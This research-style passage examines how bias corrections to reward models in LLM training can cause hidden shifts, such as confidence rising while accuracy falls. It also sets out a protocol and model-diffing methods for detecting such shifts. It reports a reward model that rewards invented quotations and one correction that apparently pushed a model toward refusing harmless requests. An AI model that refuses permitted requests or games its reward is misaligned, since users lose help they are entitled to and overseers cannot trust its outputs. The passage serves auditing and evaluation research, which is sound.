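| True quality | No other surface feature changed | Another surface feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a hidden shift |
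| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They classify their own GRPO run with the strongest length penalty as harmful substitution, because confidence rose and trivia accuracy fell. When quality improves, the developer has little reason to look further and can easily miss a shift. The next round of corrections then starts from a model with a new bias.

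A feature counts as a surface feature here only if it has no bearing on quality once the other features are known. Length often fails this condition because a longer answer can contain more useful detail, so the classification may miss some shifts.

The result of a correction can also depend on which stored responses the developer used to design it. In one simulation, the reward rose with length over one range of lengths and fell over another, so the measured slope of reward against length depended on the average length of the stored responses. Changing only that average changed the outcome from harmful substitution to success with a hidden shift.

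### Identical scores, opposite results

In an invented example, a reward model gives long answers a bonus that multiplies their odds by four. Models A and B start from different reference models, but after training on this reward, both write long answers 80% of the time. The developer then removes the bonus. Under the best policy for the new reward, the odds of a long answer fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each model writes long answers half the time. The mix of answers within each length stays the same.

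| Share of answers | Among long answers | Among short answers | Overall, original reward | Overall, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, confident | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model A, right | 50% | 70% | 54% | 60% |
| Model B, confident | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |
| Model B, right | 70% | 50% | 66% | 60% |

The correction makes model A more accurate without making it sound more confident, but it leads to harmful substitution in model B. Developers can't detect this difference using stored answers from other models, because any score calculated from those answers is the same whether they go on to train A or B. This is true even if they know exactly which stored answers are right.

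Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They hold β, the stored responses, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed, and construct four reference models for which every score based on the stored responses is identical. The best policy for each reference model still has a different outcome: success, success with a hidden shift, substitution or overcorrection. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them.

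In the proof, three features of a response follow bell curves. They can be thought of as length, confidence and true quality. The original reward adds the three together and the correction removes length. With every feature measured in standard deviations, the correction changes the policy's averages by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}$$

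where ρ is the correlation between two features in the reference model's own responses. The table shows the four cases with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a hidden shift |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
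| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The theorem shows that such reference models can exist, not that they are common. It assumes that training finds the best policy and that the stored responses don't come from the reference model. If they do, a developer who knows β can use the formula for the best policy to reweight them and estimate the outcome of training without running it. That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy favours responses that the reference model rarely produces.

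A reward model's scores on stored responses only partly predict the quality of a policy optimised against it. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, Xueru Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

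It also matters when in training a model is tested. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained with two versions of an AI judge that reasons before it gives a score. With the version trained for judging, the policy peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460. With the off-the-shelf version, the policy had a rating of 542 at the same step.

A reward calibrated on other models' answers can also remain reliable when training a new one. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a reward on answers from four models and used it to train a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to give answers the reward overrated. But showing this required checking the policy's own answers, 25,600 in each run, against an answer key.

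### What the trained policy's responses can reveal

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that responses from the trained policies are enough to identify the outcome. The developer must measure true quality and every surface feature in responses from two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by how quality and these features change between the two policies, so the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

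A test that checks a list of features covers only those features. If a developer measures length, confidence and sycophancy, a clean result rules out a shift in those three but doesn't show whether refusals changed.

The theorem also assumes that true quality is known, while real tests use substitutes for it. In the GRPO experiment, a developer who measured quality only with MMLU would have seen no harm.

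Averages can hide a change too. If a model used to state 90% confidence on easy questions and 50% on hard ones, and now states 70% on both, its average confidence on an evenly split test is unchanged, but readers can no longer use it to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Random variation causes the opposite problem, false alarms, because no measured change is ever exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as real when it exceeds about two standard errors. If they test ten independent features and none has really changed, this rule will still give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. They accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a substitution.

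### A length correction that passed its own test

To see whether the gap affects published methods, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the curve from the scores. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and five reward models each picked their highest-scoring answer, once with the correction and once without.

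After the correction, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts together, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. GRPO and picking the best answer with a reward model both compare answers to the same prompt, so for these uses the figure for all prompts together overstates how much bias the correction removed.

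The two measures can disagree because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose essays generally score higher than one-line factual answers, but length makes no difference among essays on the same topic. The curve rises with length, so subtracting it takes more points from the longer essays and creates a preference for short ones.

The win rate in the table is the length-adjusted share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the answer picked with the correction.

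| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, before | After | Win rate | Change in GSM8K accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1 RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −3.6 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.0 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | +0.4 |

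Two reward models picked significantly worse answers with the correction and two picked significantly better ones, though all the differences in win rate were small. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure confidence in the selected answers, so they couldn't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection. They also used the correction only at its default strength and didn't train a policy. Huang and colleagues had reported win rate gains of about 7 to 9.5 percentage points after DPO with their corrected rewards.

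The re-test is better evidence that the statistic was badly chosen than that there is a gap between stored and trained responses. A developer could have found this problem before training by calculating within-prompt correlations from stored responses, provided there were several for each prompt.

The other correction in the re-test, which Fein and colleagues developed, reduced the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval for all five reward models. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.6 points with the oldest reward model and changed by no more than 0.2 points with the others. But Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing.

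### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed the bias without a hidden shift.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the 30 works, although for two of them the evidence came from the re-test. Twelve others reported better quality but didn't measure enough other features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the works measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature that shifted in the GRPO experiment.

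One of the thirteen shows how a length correction might affect refusals. George Wang, Donoway and Murfet gave less weight to preference pairs that encouraged shortcuts, including some in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The retrained reward model was 44 percentage points less accurate on one set of safety-related comparisons, and the model seems to have shifted towards short refusals of harmless requests. They didn't train a policy with it, so we don't know whether a policy would have learned to refuse more.

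The survey doesn't show that the other corrections failed. Many may have worked, and most of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed this standard. Even the GRPO experiment doesn't fully meet the standard, because Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference models and used only one.

### A protocol for testing a penalty

The theorems and the experiments in earlier sections suggest the following test for a phrase, length or tone penalty:

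1. Train matched copies of the model without the penalty and at two or more strengths, using the same set of random seeds at each strength.
2. Repeat the experiment with a reference model from a different family.
3. Have every trained copy answer new prompts, including prompts for tasks where the penalty never applied.
4. Measure the targeted feature and the features in the table below, then compare each penalised copy with its control.

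| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Ask for a probability with each answer and compare it with accuracy; count hedges in ordinary answers |
| Factual accuracy | Use questions that need a free-text answer as well as multiple-choice ones |
| Sycophancy | Question the model's right answers; state false beliefs, and true ones as a check |
| Diversity | Sample many answers to one prompt and count those that are both usable and different in meaning |
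| Refusals | Use harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them |

The person or model that judges quality should be independent of the reward. A judge model that follows the same scoring instructions as the reward model is likely to make the same mistakes.

Testing a penalty at several strengths helps explain a drop in performance. Suppose accuracy is 60% without the penalty and 55% at full strength. If it is 62% at half strength, the full penalty was too strong. If it is 58% at half strength and no weaker penalty improves on 60%, the penalty is probably removing something useful, and weakening it will only reduce the harm.

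Many apparent differences between training methods disappear with enough seeds. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of choosing or weighting the data for GRPO, with 12 matched seeds for each. None of the eight methods that selected or reweighted examples clearly beat uniform sampling. In the length-penalty experiment, four seeds left a wide confidence interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty strength. Halving its width would take about four times as many runs.

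The number of training runs therefore rises quickly. Three strengths and four seeds required 12 runs of a small model. Lamparth and colleagues kept this affordable by training only a small set of added weights, on rented hardware with a single graphics processor. A second reference model would double the total to 24, and using 12 seeds instead of four would then raise it to 72. That many runs are feasible with a small model, but a leading company could hardly do them with its largest one.

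A first check that takes less compute is to sample many answers from the model before training and use the corrected reward to pick the best one. This can reveal a correlated change, such as more confident answers. But it can't show whether the change would spread to other tasks, because the model's weights stay the same.

### Looking for changes nobody listed

No list of features will include everything that could change. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit by Zifan Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy of the reward model used in the GRPO experiment. Of 17 features tested, 10 raised the reward although an AI judge disliked them. They included an invented quotation from a named official and triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to check for.

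*Model diffing* searches for differences between two models without a fixed list of things to check. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method in which both models answer the same varied prompts and a third model notes how each pair of answers differs. The method then groups similar notes and turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "Model A apologises more".

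Such a search can easily find differences that are due only to chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) therefore adds statistical tests that limit the share of false discoveries among the reported differences. It reports that the method avoided spurious findings when a change to the model had no effect.

*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next token, rather than their finished answers. Differences in these probabilities can reveal the effects of fine-tuning even on text unrelated to the trained behaviour. This method could help developers find missing hedges, which they can't search for the way OpenAI searched for goblins. If a penalty has made "I think" less likely in stories or medical answers, the probabilities should show it even where neither model writes the phrase.

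A developer can also look for risks before training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a test in which an AI auditor reads a set of training examples and predicts the unexpected behaviour they will cause. A grader then compares the prediction with what the trained model does. For an output-level penalty, the auditor could read high-scoring and low-scoring responses instead, and its predictions could suggest features to add to the list.

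Model diffing has already found side effects of training on narrow traits. *AuditBench* (2026) describes comparing three models trained to have particular quirks, such as growing more peppy or promoting themselves, with the model before training. The trained models sometimes wandered off topic or stated facts they couldn't know, such as a model's exact number of parameters. There was no matched control, so these problems may come from fine-tuning in general, as the researchers suspect.
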